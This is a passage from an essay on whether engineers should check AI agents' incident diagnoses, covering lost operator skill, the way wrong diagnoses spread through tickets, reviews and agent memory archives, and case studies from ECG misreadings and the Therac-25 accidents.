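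An engineer has no complete list of possible faults, so doing the same would be riskier. A measurement that has been redundant in the last fifty incidents may be the only one that distinguishes a new fault from a familiar one. Skipping it does no harm until the new fault occurs.

The experiments also lacked conditions the theory requires. Checking was easy, so the students had little to gain by skipping it, and the alarm showed them when a repair had failed. Two hours under these conditions is too short a time to contradict the security manager's fear that a team would gradually stop reviewing a model it uses every day.

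### How lost practice changes the calculation

This section has so far treated *d* and *c* as constant, but both depend on the operator's skill. An engineer who regularly investigates incidents knows where to look and recognises readings that do not fit, while one who has only read summaries for two years will probably take longer over a check and miss more.

Suppose that lost practice halves the chance of catching an error (to *d* = 0.35) and lengthens a check to 35 minutes. The agent is still wrong 10% of the time, and the team still loses 510 minutes to each undetected error. A check now saves an average of 0.1 × 0.35 × 510 = 17.9 minutes, about half the time it takes, so the team should now skip it, even though checking was worthwhile before.

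If nobody checks, the team loses an average of 51 minutes per diagnosis to the agent's mistakes, the same as before its engineers fell out of practice. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, however, the team is no longer complacent, because more checking would only waste time. The team reached this point partly by skipping checks that were worthwhile when its engineers were in practice.

This suggests the rule undervalues checks because it covers only one diagnosis at a time. A check that finds no error still gives the operator practice, which makes later checks quicker and more likely to succeed. A team could add the value of that practice to the left-hand side of the rule, but it would have to know how fast skill declines without practice.

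In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made the best-known argument that operators' skill does decline. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plants in which computers ran the process and people took over when something went wrong. She distinguished the physical skill of controlling a plant from the mental skill of diagnosing its faults, and thought both would decline.

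Bainbridge argues that diagnosis would suffer because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Classroom teaching is no substitute, because without practical exercises people will probably not understand much of the theory or remember it. She feared that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Palcuie has the same worry about engineers who start their careers with Claude.

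She also noticed that skilled operators keep a mental picture of what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer lacks this picture and must decide on minimal information until they have had time to look around. An engineer woken by a pager is in a similar position, and the agent's summary may be the only picture they have. Checking the summary therefore takes more effort, even for someone whose long-term knowledge is intact.

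The final irony in Bainbridge's paper is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She reasons carefully from what psychologists knew about memory and skill, but gives few measurements of how much skill people lose or how quickly.

### Measurements of lost skill

In the AutoCAMS experiments, Manzey and colleagues reported that the students kept their ability to diagnose faults. However, those whose aid also carried out the repair did not improve at keeping the damaged system stable by hand, whereas the others did. This may be because the students practised diagnosis by opening most of the evidence every time, but had no reason to practise the control actions that the aid performed. If so, operators who check an agent's diagnoses may keep much of the skill they need to check them.

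The most prominent field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a 2025 observational study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced an AI that points out possible growths. Working without the AI, these doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

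Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. An earlier randomised trial also found that this type of AI did not improve detection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the field evidence for lost skill consists of one disputed study, an analogy with aviation and some small or correlational findings.

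Controlled experiments show a clearer effect, but over much shorter periods and on simpler tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 308 people learned to solve fraction problems with an AI assistant and 277 learned without one. The assistant improved performance while people had it. After the researchers removed it, the people who had used it solved 71% of the last three problems, a lower share than the other group. They also skipped 10% of those problems, but the two groups' skip rates did not differ significantly in statistical terms. People who have just had answers on request may be less willing to work for them, so the drop may reflect a loss of patience as well as a lack of skill.

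In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the slower group may have been weaker to begin with. People's results with the AI also overstated their later unaided results, by 0.22 items a minute on average. A manager who judges engineers' skill by the incidents they resolved with an agent could similarly overestimate it, and not find out until the agent failed.

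None of these studies involved incidents, and only the colonoscopy study involved people who already had the skill. The fraction and puzzle experiments measured how well people learn, so their results apply more to junior engineers than to senior ones.

The measured effects are also smaller than the drop in the worked example. The doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth. If an engineer's chance of catching an error fell by the same proportion, from 70% to about 55%, a 20-minute check would still save the team about 28 minutes. It would stop being worthwhile only if it also took more than 28 minutes. Teams should therefore watch for the decline in the example but not treat it as an established result.

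Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that agents will shorten most incidents but that complex ones will take much longer, because routine incidents are how engineers safely learn how their systems fail. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports a similar argument, called the "Leftover Principle", that when automation handles the routine problems, people are left with the hard ones and have had less practice. Kalache works at Rootly, which runs incident simulations with Uptime Labs, and Uptime Labs hosted the discussion that InfoQ reports, so both companies would benefit if engineers worried about this. A company could easily test Kalache's prediction by comparing the time to resolve routine and complex incidents separately, before and after it introduced an agent. If routine incidents were common enough, the overall average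 would fall even if complex incidents took longer.

### The case for leaving investigation to agents

Some engineers think companies should let people lose these skills. Papapanagiotou and colleagues object to preserving manual skills artificially because, they argue, these skills cannot scale. Google expects AI coding tools to increase the amount of new code up to fourfold. More changes produce more incidents unless each change becomes safer, and the number of engineers will not grow at the same rate. People who have to approve everything become tired and approve without reading. Each year, a 20-minute check delays more of the operator's other work.

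Google's engineers would therefore spend their time measuring *p* and reducing *L*. They test their agents every night against recent incidents, and human experts verify some of the answers used for grading. They draw these cases from a range of incidents, which avoids the bias of counting only errors that happen to surface. To limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, a separate control system simulates each action before it runs, checks for risks such as insufficient capacity, and passes risky actions to a person. An agent that cannot find the cause hands over its whole investigation. If all this works, an individual operator's check adds little, since the company already knows the error rate and has reduced the harm errors can do.

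Part of this argument is stronger for actions than for diagnoses. The control system can check whether moving traffic is safe, but not whether the traffic caused the incident. After a repair, AI Operator waits to see whether the alert clears and stops if it does, so a restart that hides a fault for a month would pass this test. The nightly tests also score whether the agent's mitigation matches the correct one in every detail. Some of the correct answers come from on-call staff, who accept, change or reject suggested answers after an incident. If staff accept those suggestions without checking, the measured error rate will be too low.

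In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies designed alarms, dashboards and on-call rotations around a shortage of human attention. They set alarm thresholds high because every alarm might wake someone, so they ignore weak signals, such as a slight rise in response times, until these become an outage. An agent can look at thousands of such signals and investigate several explanations at once. Tane proposes that agents respond to everything, close false alarms, prepare repairs with the evidence attached, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel". Engineers would then spend their time making judgements instead of piecing together what happened.

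The rule compares checking a diagnosis with not checking it, but this argument makes the strong point that a company also has to consider incidents nobody would otherwise have investigated. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time may still prevent more failures than a skilled engineer who sees only one signal in a hundred, and it lets people sleep. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses Claude as first responder when its own system for building and releasing code fails. A failed build usually delays a release without affecting customers, so this is a sensible place to accept an agent's first diagnosis.

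Checking can also do harm. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a control system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also argued that when a company installs a computer because its judgement is better than an operator's, the operator cannot meaningfully check its decisions and can at most decide whether they seem acceptable. Operators may soon be in that position with an agent that searches hundreds of logs in a few minutes, if they are not already. Asking them to approve its conclusions would then protect nobody and mostly ensure there was someone to blame.

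Tane, who is building a product of this kind, proposes a simple trial. A team takes its noisiest alarm, has an agent post its findings before any engineer looks, and counts over two weeks how often an engineer concludes something that the agent did not. This would be a reasonable test of whether the agent can take over that alarm, but it would reveal little about rare failures. An agent with no disagreements in 20 firings could still have an error rate of 14%. Reading the agent's answer first could also influence the engineers' conclusions, as the AI's predictions influenced the nurses. The result would be more informative if, for at least some firings, an engineer wrote down a conclusion before reading the agent's.

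### Familiar and unfamiliar incidents

Both sides of this dispute can accept the same average error rate and still disagree, because the average may combine very different kinds of incident. Suppose the agent misdiagnoses 4% of familiar incidents, which make up 90 of every 100, and 64% of the other ten, which are unfamiliar. Its overall error rate is still 10%. With the team's original figures for the other quantities, a check saves about 14 minutes on a familiar incident and 228 on an unfamiliar one, before subtracting the time the check takes. The team should check only the unfamiliar incidents, for a net gain of about 2,085 minutes per 100 incidents, compared with 1,570 if it checked everything.

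This is close to what Tane and Google propose, and it would be worthwhile even for a team that was somewhat out of practice. At the lower level of skill in the earlier example, checking an unfamiliar incident would still save about 114 minutes and take 35 minutes. But someone has to recognise which incidents are unfamiliar. If the agent flags only half of them, the team gains about 1,040 minutes, which is less than it would gain by checking everything. The agent would have to flag at least eight of the ten for the team to gain more.

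The case for leaving investigation to agents therefore assumes that *p* is low for the incidents agents close by themselves, and that agents recognise most of the incidents where *p* is not low. Google's plan also assumes that enough people will still be able to investigate the incidents agents hand over, even if designing safeguards has replaced most of their practice. The case for preserving human skill assumes that practice on routine incidents helps people with unfamiliar ones, that people catch errors agents miss, and that agents will not improve so quickly that the skill becomes unnecessary before anyone needs it. This last assumption is uncertain because agents have improved rapidly on OpenRCA.

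An agent can fail to recognise an unfamiliar fault when its symptoms are familiar. Claude, for example, repeatedly diagnosed a lost cache as a shortage of servers. An agent told to page someone only for novel problems would probably have added servers and paged no one. A person on call might not have done better, unless they had seen that outage before, as Palcuie had.

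## How an accepted diagnosis becomes the record that people and agents start from

Suppose a company's agent makes the mistake that Claude kept making, and blames a surge in demand for errors caused by a lost cache. The on-call engineer adds servers as the agent recommends, the errors fall, and the incident is over. The wrong diagnosis stays in the company's incident archive, which holds the tickets, reviews and lessons that people and agents consult when a new incident occurs. Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, observe that the causes an analyst identifies determine how a company responds to accidents, whatever the actual causes were.

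### From the ticket to the next incident

In this invented example, the engineer accepted the diagnosis as a good enough reason to add servers that night. This committed the engineer to little, because extra servers do little harm. But the engineer then closed the ticket with "insufficient capacity" as the cause, and that entry looks the same as a verified one. The agent had also considered a cache failure, which no longer appears in the closed ticket.

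At the end of the shift, the engineer hands over to a colleague. At Anthropic, Palcuie has Claude write these handovers, so the incoming engineer reads one paragraph with links instead of the 200 to 400 messages that the London team wrote during the day. Palcuie calls this probably the least complicated benefit of using AI on call. It surely saves time, since the incoming engineer mainly needs to know what is still broken. But in the example, the handover omits the best evidence against the diagnosis, a message from a colleague who had noticed that the number of new customer requests never rose. Nobody had answered it. The message still exists, but the incoming engineer would need a reason to look for it.

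A few days later, someone has to write the post-incident review. Palcuie gives Claude the chat channel, the transcript of the video call and a template, and gets back a readable draft. These sources mostly record what people believed and did during the incident, so if everyone in the channel talked about capacity, the draft will focus on capacity too. Palcuie used to give this job to less experienced engineers. Everyone hated piecing together the timeline by hand, but doing so made someone go through the events again in order. In the example, that person might have seen that the cache failed before the load went up. An engineer who edits a finished draft has less reason to check the order of events.

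Palcuie says that when unvetted drafts spread through a company, "there's a loss of truth that happens, and I've seen it". He gives no example or count, so this is one engineer's experience, though his company uses AI heavily. His team's to-dos for uncertain claims help only when the model treats a claim as uncertain, which the agent in the example did not do.

By the time anyone questions a review, the evidence may be gone. Companies often delete detailed telemetry after some weeks, and they may never have recorded the fact needed to settle the question. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes this problem in a stock-trading system whose code was largely written by language-model agents under human direction. The system did badly for part of 2026 and then recovered strongly. Its code and configuration changed during the same months, and it had not stored which version produced each recommendation.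 Liu and Chen concluded that their archive could not establish a cause, and they left the question open. Someone filling in a "root cause" field might well have written that the market turned against the system and then turned back, since that would also fit the results.

Companies also compile statistics from reviews. The online fashion retailer Zalando has thousands of them, and a person needs 15 to 20 minutes to read one carefully. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) explains how a chain of language models turns these reviews into a one-page report on why a particular kind of data store keeps failing. The models summarise each review, select those in which that technology played a direct part, reduce each to a digest of at most five sentences, and look for patterns across the digests.

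Zalando instructs the models not to guess, to say when a review is unclear, and to remove speculation. It had good reason for these rules, because the first, small models it tried invented material in up to 40% of cases. But the rule against speculation would also remove an engineer's comment that "it might have been the cache", even if the comment had reached the review. The incident would then be classified as another "capacity" incident.

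About 10% of the time, even the better model that Zalando now uses attributes an incident to a technology that the review merely mentions. To catch such mistakes, engineers compare a random 10% to 20% of the summaries with the original reviews. They can find errors that the models added, but not errors that were already in the reviews. Kolesnikov acknowledges that the root causes given in the reviews "reflect team assumptions".

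The statistics are still useful. They showed that incidents with Amazon's S3 storage consistently came from misconfigured deployments, so Zalando automated its checks on such changes, and Kolesnikov credits this with preventing a quarter of later data-store incidents. A pattern based on many reviews can still be accurate when some of them are wrong, if the errors are scattered. An agent that makes the same mistake every time, as Claude did with the cache, is more likely to distort the statistics, because its repeated errors can look like a real pattern.

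When the errors return, the engineer or the agent searches the archive for similar incidents. The search returns a reviewed incident with the same symptoms, a stated cause and a repair that worked. The record omits the cache, the flat number of new requests and the fact that nobody checked the diagnosis. The old diagnosis therefore looks like evidence that the same cause is responsible again. If the agent reaches the same conclusion, the archive will contain two incidents that seem to confirm each other.

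### Why people keep a first explanation

People who see an answer before making a judgement tend to judge closer to that answer than they otherwise would, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Professional investigators may not see it as a danger. In *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, MacLean (2010) surveyed investigators of industrial incidents, who typically knew the people and equipment involved beforehand and thought this knowledge mostly helped them.

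A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues tested how a first answer from a computer affects doctors reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most modern ECG machines print their own interpretation. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) summarises the trial. Hospital doctors in training read two equally difficult sets of ECGs, one with the computer's interpretation and one without. A correct interpretation from the computer raised their accuracy from 53% to 68%, and a wrong one lowered it from 57% to 48%.

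The doctors may have deferred to the computer on purpose, so anchoring may not explain the whole effect. Many people who accept a wrong diagnosis would also not have found the right one themselves. In the trial, doctors working without the computer misread 43% of the ECGs that it got wrong, and seeing its wrong answer raised that by nine percentage points.

Corrections do not fully undo a first explanation either. In an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had caused it, but some readers later learned that there had been no such materials. People who have read the correction typically still draw on the paint and gas when asked what could have caused the explosions, a pattern called the continued influence effect.

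Misinformation can continue to influence people even when they remember the correction well, according to *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). Giving participants a detailed explanation of this effect beforehand made them rely less on the outdated information but did not stop them from using it. A general reminder that published facts are not always properly checked helped even less.

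These participants were reading a made-up news story and had nothing at stake, so engineers may do better. Still, an engineer could read that the capacity diagnosis was wrong, remember the correction, and think of capacity first at the next outage anyway. People who never saw the correction may still find the wrong cause in the ticket, the handover, the review or the statistics, because correcting one of these does not change the others.

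### Heart rhythms that a computer misread

Teaching material from Tufts Medicine describes "diagnosis momentum", in which a possible diagnosis passes from patient to paramedic to nurse to physician until everyone treats it as definite and stops considering alternatives. This can happen without anyone being careless, because it is usually sensible to rely on a colleague's findings.

Two studies traced misread ECGs through patients' records. Both concern atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. To lower that risk, doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A patient wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation faces the risk of bleeding without the benefit.

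Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reread 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation and looked up what had happened to the patients whose label was wrong (*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*). Lindow and colleagues did much the same for every ECG from 31 Swedish health centres over six months that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm for which doctors prescribe the same anticoagulants.

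| | Hospital patients (2004) | Swedish primary care (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the computer's label | 1,085 | 988 |
| Label wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Doctor left the error standing | 92 of 382 (24%) | 36 of the 77 whose doctor's reading was on file (47%) |
| Wrong treatment | 39 patients, with drugs including anticoagulants | 12 patients, with anticoagulants |

The doctors in the hospital study also ordered unnecessary tests for 90 patients. In 43 patients, the computer's error became a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, the form that comes and goes. This diagnosis is particularly hard to disprove because a normal ECG a month later is expected between episodes. A company that blames an outage on a brief surge in demand has the same problem, because months of normal service are not evidence against that explanation.

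Five of the 12 Swedish patients on unnecessary anticoagulants later got a correct diagnosis, either at a follow-up or from the regional service that supervises such treatment. None of the 12 had a recorded major bleed. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the computer's diagnosis every time. Lindow and colleagues add that a diagnosis tends to "stick" to a patient and can affect later care, although they did not measure this.

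How many errors doctors leave uncorrected depends on the doctors and the case. Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care requires very broad knowledge, so its doctors cannot all be expert ECG readers. They cite a simulated-case experiment by Hillson and colleagues in which only 24% of primary-care doctors corrected one wrong rhythm reading and 10% corrected another.

These studies are the most direct evidence of how an unchecked machine diagnosis enters a permanent record and then affects later decisions. They involve working doctors and real patients, unlike the laboratory experiments on fault diagnosis. But the software is much simpler than an AI agent and gives a diagnosis without explaining it. Some of the doctors would also have misread the ECG without the software, as many did in Tsai's trial.

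Experts found these mistakes by rereading the original ECGs, in the Swedish case years later. They could do so only because the hospitals and health centres had kept the recordings. If a company keeps its diagnoses but deletes the telemetry, nobody can recheck those diagnoses against the original data.

### What agents do with stored diagnoses

The team behind Kiro wants its triage agent to learn from every incident, so that when an identical alarm fires, the agent starts where the last investigation ended. According to Somarouthu, software condenses closed tickets into an archive of past investigations, which later sessions query first. When an engineer corrects the agent, the correction goes into every future session.

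This arrangement once failed because the program that captured lessons accepted whatever text was pending when a session ended. When something interrupted a session, the program saved ticket comments word for word in the store of corrections, and later sessions treated them as operating guidance. A ticket comment may be a guess or a question from someone who has just joined the call, but nothing showed the agent that it wasn't an engineer's correction.

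The team now checks the structure of each lesson before saving it and prunes the store every night. These checks should keep out stray comments, but a wrong diagnosis in the correct format would pass. In another case, a single outdated line in a reference document misled the agent on several tickets before anyone noticed. Engineers now look for the document that misled the agent and correct it as well as the answer. Somarouthu concludes that without careful curation such a system "compounds garbage as efficiently as knowledge". He does not say whether anyone verifies the diagnosis in a closed ticket before it enters the archive.

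Meta relies more explicitly on people at this point. In *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, Mitra (2026) says that an engineer reviews each of the agent's investigations and adjusts its instructions for the next one. In his example, errors on a recommendation service rose five minutes after a configuration change, and the agent attributed the errors to the change with 85% confidence. The engineer approved a rollback and recorded that configuration changes cause this service's failures more often than new code does, so the agent will check them first next time.

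If the engineer is right, this saves time in every later incident. If the timing was a coincidence, the agent will start in the wrong place. At a company where teams change configurations all day, it will often find a recent change to blame. Mitra reports that the agent's first hypothesis is correct about 40% of the time. A system that learned from first hypotheses without review would store more wrong causes than right ones. Meta also groups incidents by root cause to decide which prevention work to fund, so stored errors could misdirect money too.

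Experiments confirm that agents copy mistakes from their own records. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model by today's standards. One answered questions about patient records, one planned a path for a car, and one identified attacks in network traffic. For each task, the agent retrieved the most similar tasks and their stored answers from its memory. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the new answer resembled the old one.

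| What went into memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the original examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every answer | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the known solution | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are the share of tasks each agent got right. All three agents did worse when they stored every answer than when they added no new memories, although the difference was tiny for the agent that looked for network attacks. They did best when they stored only answers known to be right, but a company seldom has a list of known solutions. Storing only the answers that a language model approved helped one agent a lot but left another worse off than adding no new memories. The network agent, whose work is closest to diagnosing incidents, was the least affected.

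To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as it completed more tasks.

They also tried cleaning up the memory by deleting records that had led to poor results. When they judged the results against known solutions, the network agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes threw out good examples. A company that uses one AI model to clean up another's memory could have the same problem.

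Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough. An agent that acts on the lesson leaves records of what it did, and a later session can draw the same lesson from them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They propose keeping the records of actions and results, writing new guidance from them for each task, and discarding that guidance afterwards.

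Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it for reuse in all four comparisons, which used simulated household chores and online shopping. The largest improvement was from 26.7% of tasks completed to 54.7%, with a weaker model, and the smallest was from 92.7% to 96.0%. These results support storing what happened separately from what someone concluded about it. For an incident archive, that would mean keeping the telemetry and the list of actions, and treating the old diagnosis as a suggestion to test again.

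The evidence that bad lessons lead to more bad lessons is weaker. In most of six settings, lessons descended from a bad one were more likely to be bad themselves. But the researchers counted a lesson as bad if agents that used it succeeded less often, and agents may have used it on harder tasks. They present the finding only as an association.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou also measured the immediate effect of a wrong lesson. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of lessons, one correct and one incorrect, and another model attempted 30 tasks using apps. It completed 23% of them with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with incorrect ones. Correct lessons clearly helped in this test, but incorrect ones did hardly any harm, since the model completed only one task fewer than it did with no lessons.

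### When memory helps

An agent without memory has to rediscover the cause each time a failure recurs, while customers wait. In the nine main settings that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested, a basic agent completed about 41% of tasks on average, and agents using the four memory designs they compared averaged 49% to 60%. OpsHarness, software that learns from earlier incidents with known causes, also made agents much more accurate on OpenRCA and on a real cloud provider's incidents.

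Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington found a similar benefit in *The Long Game*. When they gave an agent access to reviews of earlier failures, its average time to mitigation on a benchmark of staged incidents fell by 38%. The reviews came from a previous run of the same benchmark, so the agent had already encountered these faults. This is close to the best case for memory, and live incidents will often match past reviews less closely.

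Li and colleagues warn about such cases. A review may record that a service crashes without a certain setting, and stay in the archive after a rewrite has made the setting unnecessary. An agent that trusts the review will waste time on a cause that no longer exists, or put the setting back. Failures in differently arranged systems can also look alike but need different repairs.

In Li and colleagues' design, a separate agent checks whether the system is healthy again and, if so, writes the review. They admit that their repair agent sometimes raises a resource limit when it should have fixed a memory leak. The system would then look healthy for a while, and the review could recommend a higher limit for the next leak. OpsHarness avoids some of this problem by learning from causes that people have confirmed.

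### How errors build up in an archive

A simple numerical example shows how much difference checking could make. Suppose incidents arrive in batches, and for each new incident the agent retrieves one record from the previous batch as a precedent, without being able to tell whether it is right. The new diagnosis is wrong 10% of the time if the precedent is correct and 70% of the time if the precedent is wrong. The company files every diagnosis without anyone checking it.

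If *w* is the share of wrong records in one batch, the share in the next batch is

0.1 × (1 − *w*) + 0.7 × *w* = 0.1 + 0.6*w*

If the archive starts with no errors, 10% of the records in the next batch will be wrong, then 16%, then 19.6%. The share of wrong records, *w*, stops rising when each batch contains as many errors as the one before it. At that point *w* = 0.1 + 0.6*w*, so *w* = 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. Old mistakes keep producing new ones, so a quarter of the archive ends up wrong even though the agent makes a fresh mistake only 10% of the time.

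The share of wrong records ends at 25% wherever it starts. A company could pay experts to correct every record in the archive, but if it kept filing unchecked diagnoses, the share would be back to nearly 22% four batches later. If the agent drew its precedents from the whole archive, the share would rise more slowly but still end at 25%.

If people correct half of the wrong diagnoses before filing them, the share of wrong diagnoses in the next batch becomes half of 0.1 + 0.6*w*, which settles at 0.05 / 0.7, or about 7%. Correcting half of the errors therefore reduces errors in the archive by more than 70%, because a corrected record no longer misleads anyone later. With the check from the earlier example, which catches 70% of errors, people would have to check about 71 of every 100 diagnoses to correct half of the errors.

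The 70% figure is the least certain, so the table shows the results for other values. The chance of an error after a correct precedent stays at 10%.

| Chance of an error after a wrong precedent | Wrong records with no checking | Wrong records if people correct half of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| 70% | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

If nobody checks the diagnoses, the state of the archive depends heavily on how readily the agent copies earlier ones, but this hardly matters if half of the errors are corrected. A company that does not know how much its agent copies therefore has more to gain from checking than the central example suggests.

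The model can also account for why memory helps in some experiments and does harm in others. The effect depends on the quality of the archive and on how often the agent would be wrong without it. Suppose the agent would be wrong 15% of the time with no precedent. Using the unchecked archive raises its error rate to 25%. With the corrected archive, about 14% of its diagnoses are wrong before anyone corrects them, which is slightly better than having no memory. But if the agent would be wrong 40% of the time on its own, even the unchecked archive helps considerably.

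The calculation probably overstates the benefit of checking, because it assumes that people catch inherited errors as easily as new ones. Someone who checks a diagnosis against the precedent it was based on will find that the two agree. If people correct half of the errors that follow a correct precedent but only a fifth of those that follow a wrong one, the share of wrong records in the archive settles at about 10%. The model also leaves out effects that reduce errors. Some wrong repairs fail at once and expose the error, and an agent that tests a precedent against current telemetry will copy fewer mistakes.

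No one appears to have measured these rates for a live incident archive. A company with stored telemetry could estimate them by running its agent twice on each of a set of past incidents with known causes, once with a correct precedent and once with a plausible but wrong one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou did something similar with their pairs of lessons.

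## Why the same failure returns

A recurrence is a later incident that arises from the same uncorrected fault or condition. A fault can survive an incident because the team misunderstood the cause and repaired something else, or because they understood the cause but never repaired it. The next alarm looks the same either way, but checking the diagnosis more carefully helps only in the first case.

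### When the symptoms stop for another reason

Suppose an agent investigates slow responses in a booking service one evening and blames a new database query. The real fault is a memory leak, which slowly fills the memory as in Zhao and colleagues' payment example. The engineer accepts the diagnosis, removes the query and restarts the service so that the change takes effect. The restart empties the memory and fewer customers are online by then, so responses speed up at once. The engineer takes the recovery as proof of the diagnosis and closes the ticket. Eleven days later, the memory is full and the service slows down again.

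The restart would have ended the incident whatever the engineer had removed. The engineer's reasoning is still understandable, because removing the query would also have ended the incident if the query had caused it.

Restarts are common because they fix many faults. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) explains that many cloud programs hold little data of their own, so engineers can restart a slow or failed machine easily and safely. A restart doesn't fix some failures, such as those where corrupted data has spread across several machines, but in these cases the engineer can at least see that the problem remains.

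Saha and Hoi (2022), in *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps*, describe how the software company Salesforce treats a restart after a jump in memory use as temporary relief. The team that owns the service investigates the cause separately.

Automation can also hide a symptom. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the company Chime, describes an autopilot that keeps an aircraft straight by compensating for a faulty rudder. The pilots see nothing wrong until the autopilot reaches its limit and switches off, and the aircraft suddenly swerves. Software that adds servers whenever load rises can similarly hide a fault.

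How much a cleared alarm proves depends on how often it would have cleared if the diagnosis had been wrong. Let *r* be the chance that the diagnosis is right before the repair. Let *a* be the chance that the alarm clears if the diagnosis is right, and *b* the chance that it clears if the diagnosis is wrong. Once the alarm has cleared, the chance that the diagnosis is right is

*r* × *a* / (*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*)

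The table uses invented figures of 60% for *r* and 95% for *a*.

| Chance that the alarm clears even if the diagnosis is wrong | Chance that the diagnosis is right, once the alarm has cleared |
|---|---|
| 5% | 97% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 61% |

If the repair includes a restart that would relieve almost any fault, the engineer should be hardly more confident afterwards than before.

When failures are rare, a quiet period is also weak evidence that a fix worked. If a fault causes failures at random, once every 30 days on average, a system that still contains it has a 79% chance of running for a week without failing. The chance of seeing no failure falls to 5% only after about 90 days.

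An engineer could also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct diagnosis because the symptoms continue after the repair. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to software incidents, observes that correcting the original cause does not always end an incident. In one case, engineers reversed a faulty configuration change, which left an untested combination of settings that caused a further failure.

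### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and the records of American and Canadian regulators. People made the diagnoses, not an AI, but the case is still an unusually well-documented example of how a wrong diagnosis can affect what happens next.

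The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired the electron beam at a target with about 100 times the current, and the X-rays then passed through a filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. It could also move a mirror there so that staff could use a light to position the patient while the beam was off. If the beam came on at full strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. Such machines traditionally had mechanical and electrical safeguards against this, but the maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of them with software checks.

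The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The clinic's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered the beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. The physicist later estimated that the patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment dose.

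Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator followed standard procedure by pressing a key to proceed, and kept trying until the machine required a full reset. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the machine treated six more patients that day without incident. An AECL technician later estimated that the Hamilton patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

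AECL could not reproduce the failure. Its engineers suspected that one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position had failed briefly. When they created such switch errors, they found weaknesses in the design. Their tests showed that a faulty switch could cause trouble, but not that one had done so in Hamilton. A brief failure is also hard to disprove. Leveson and Turner point out that investigators can always blame a software error on a brief hardware fault unless the machine records what its software did.

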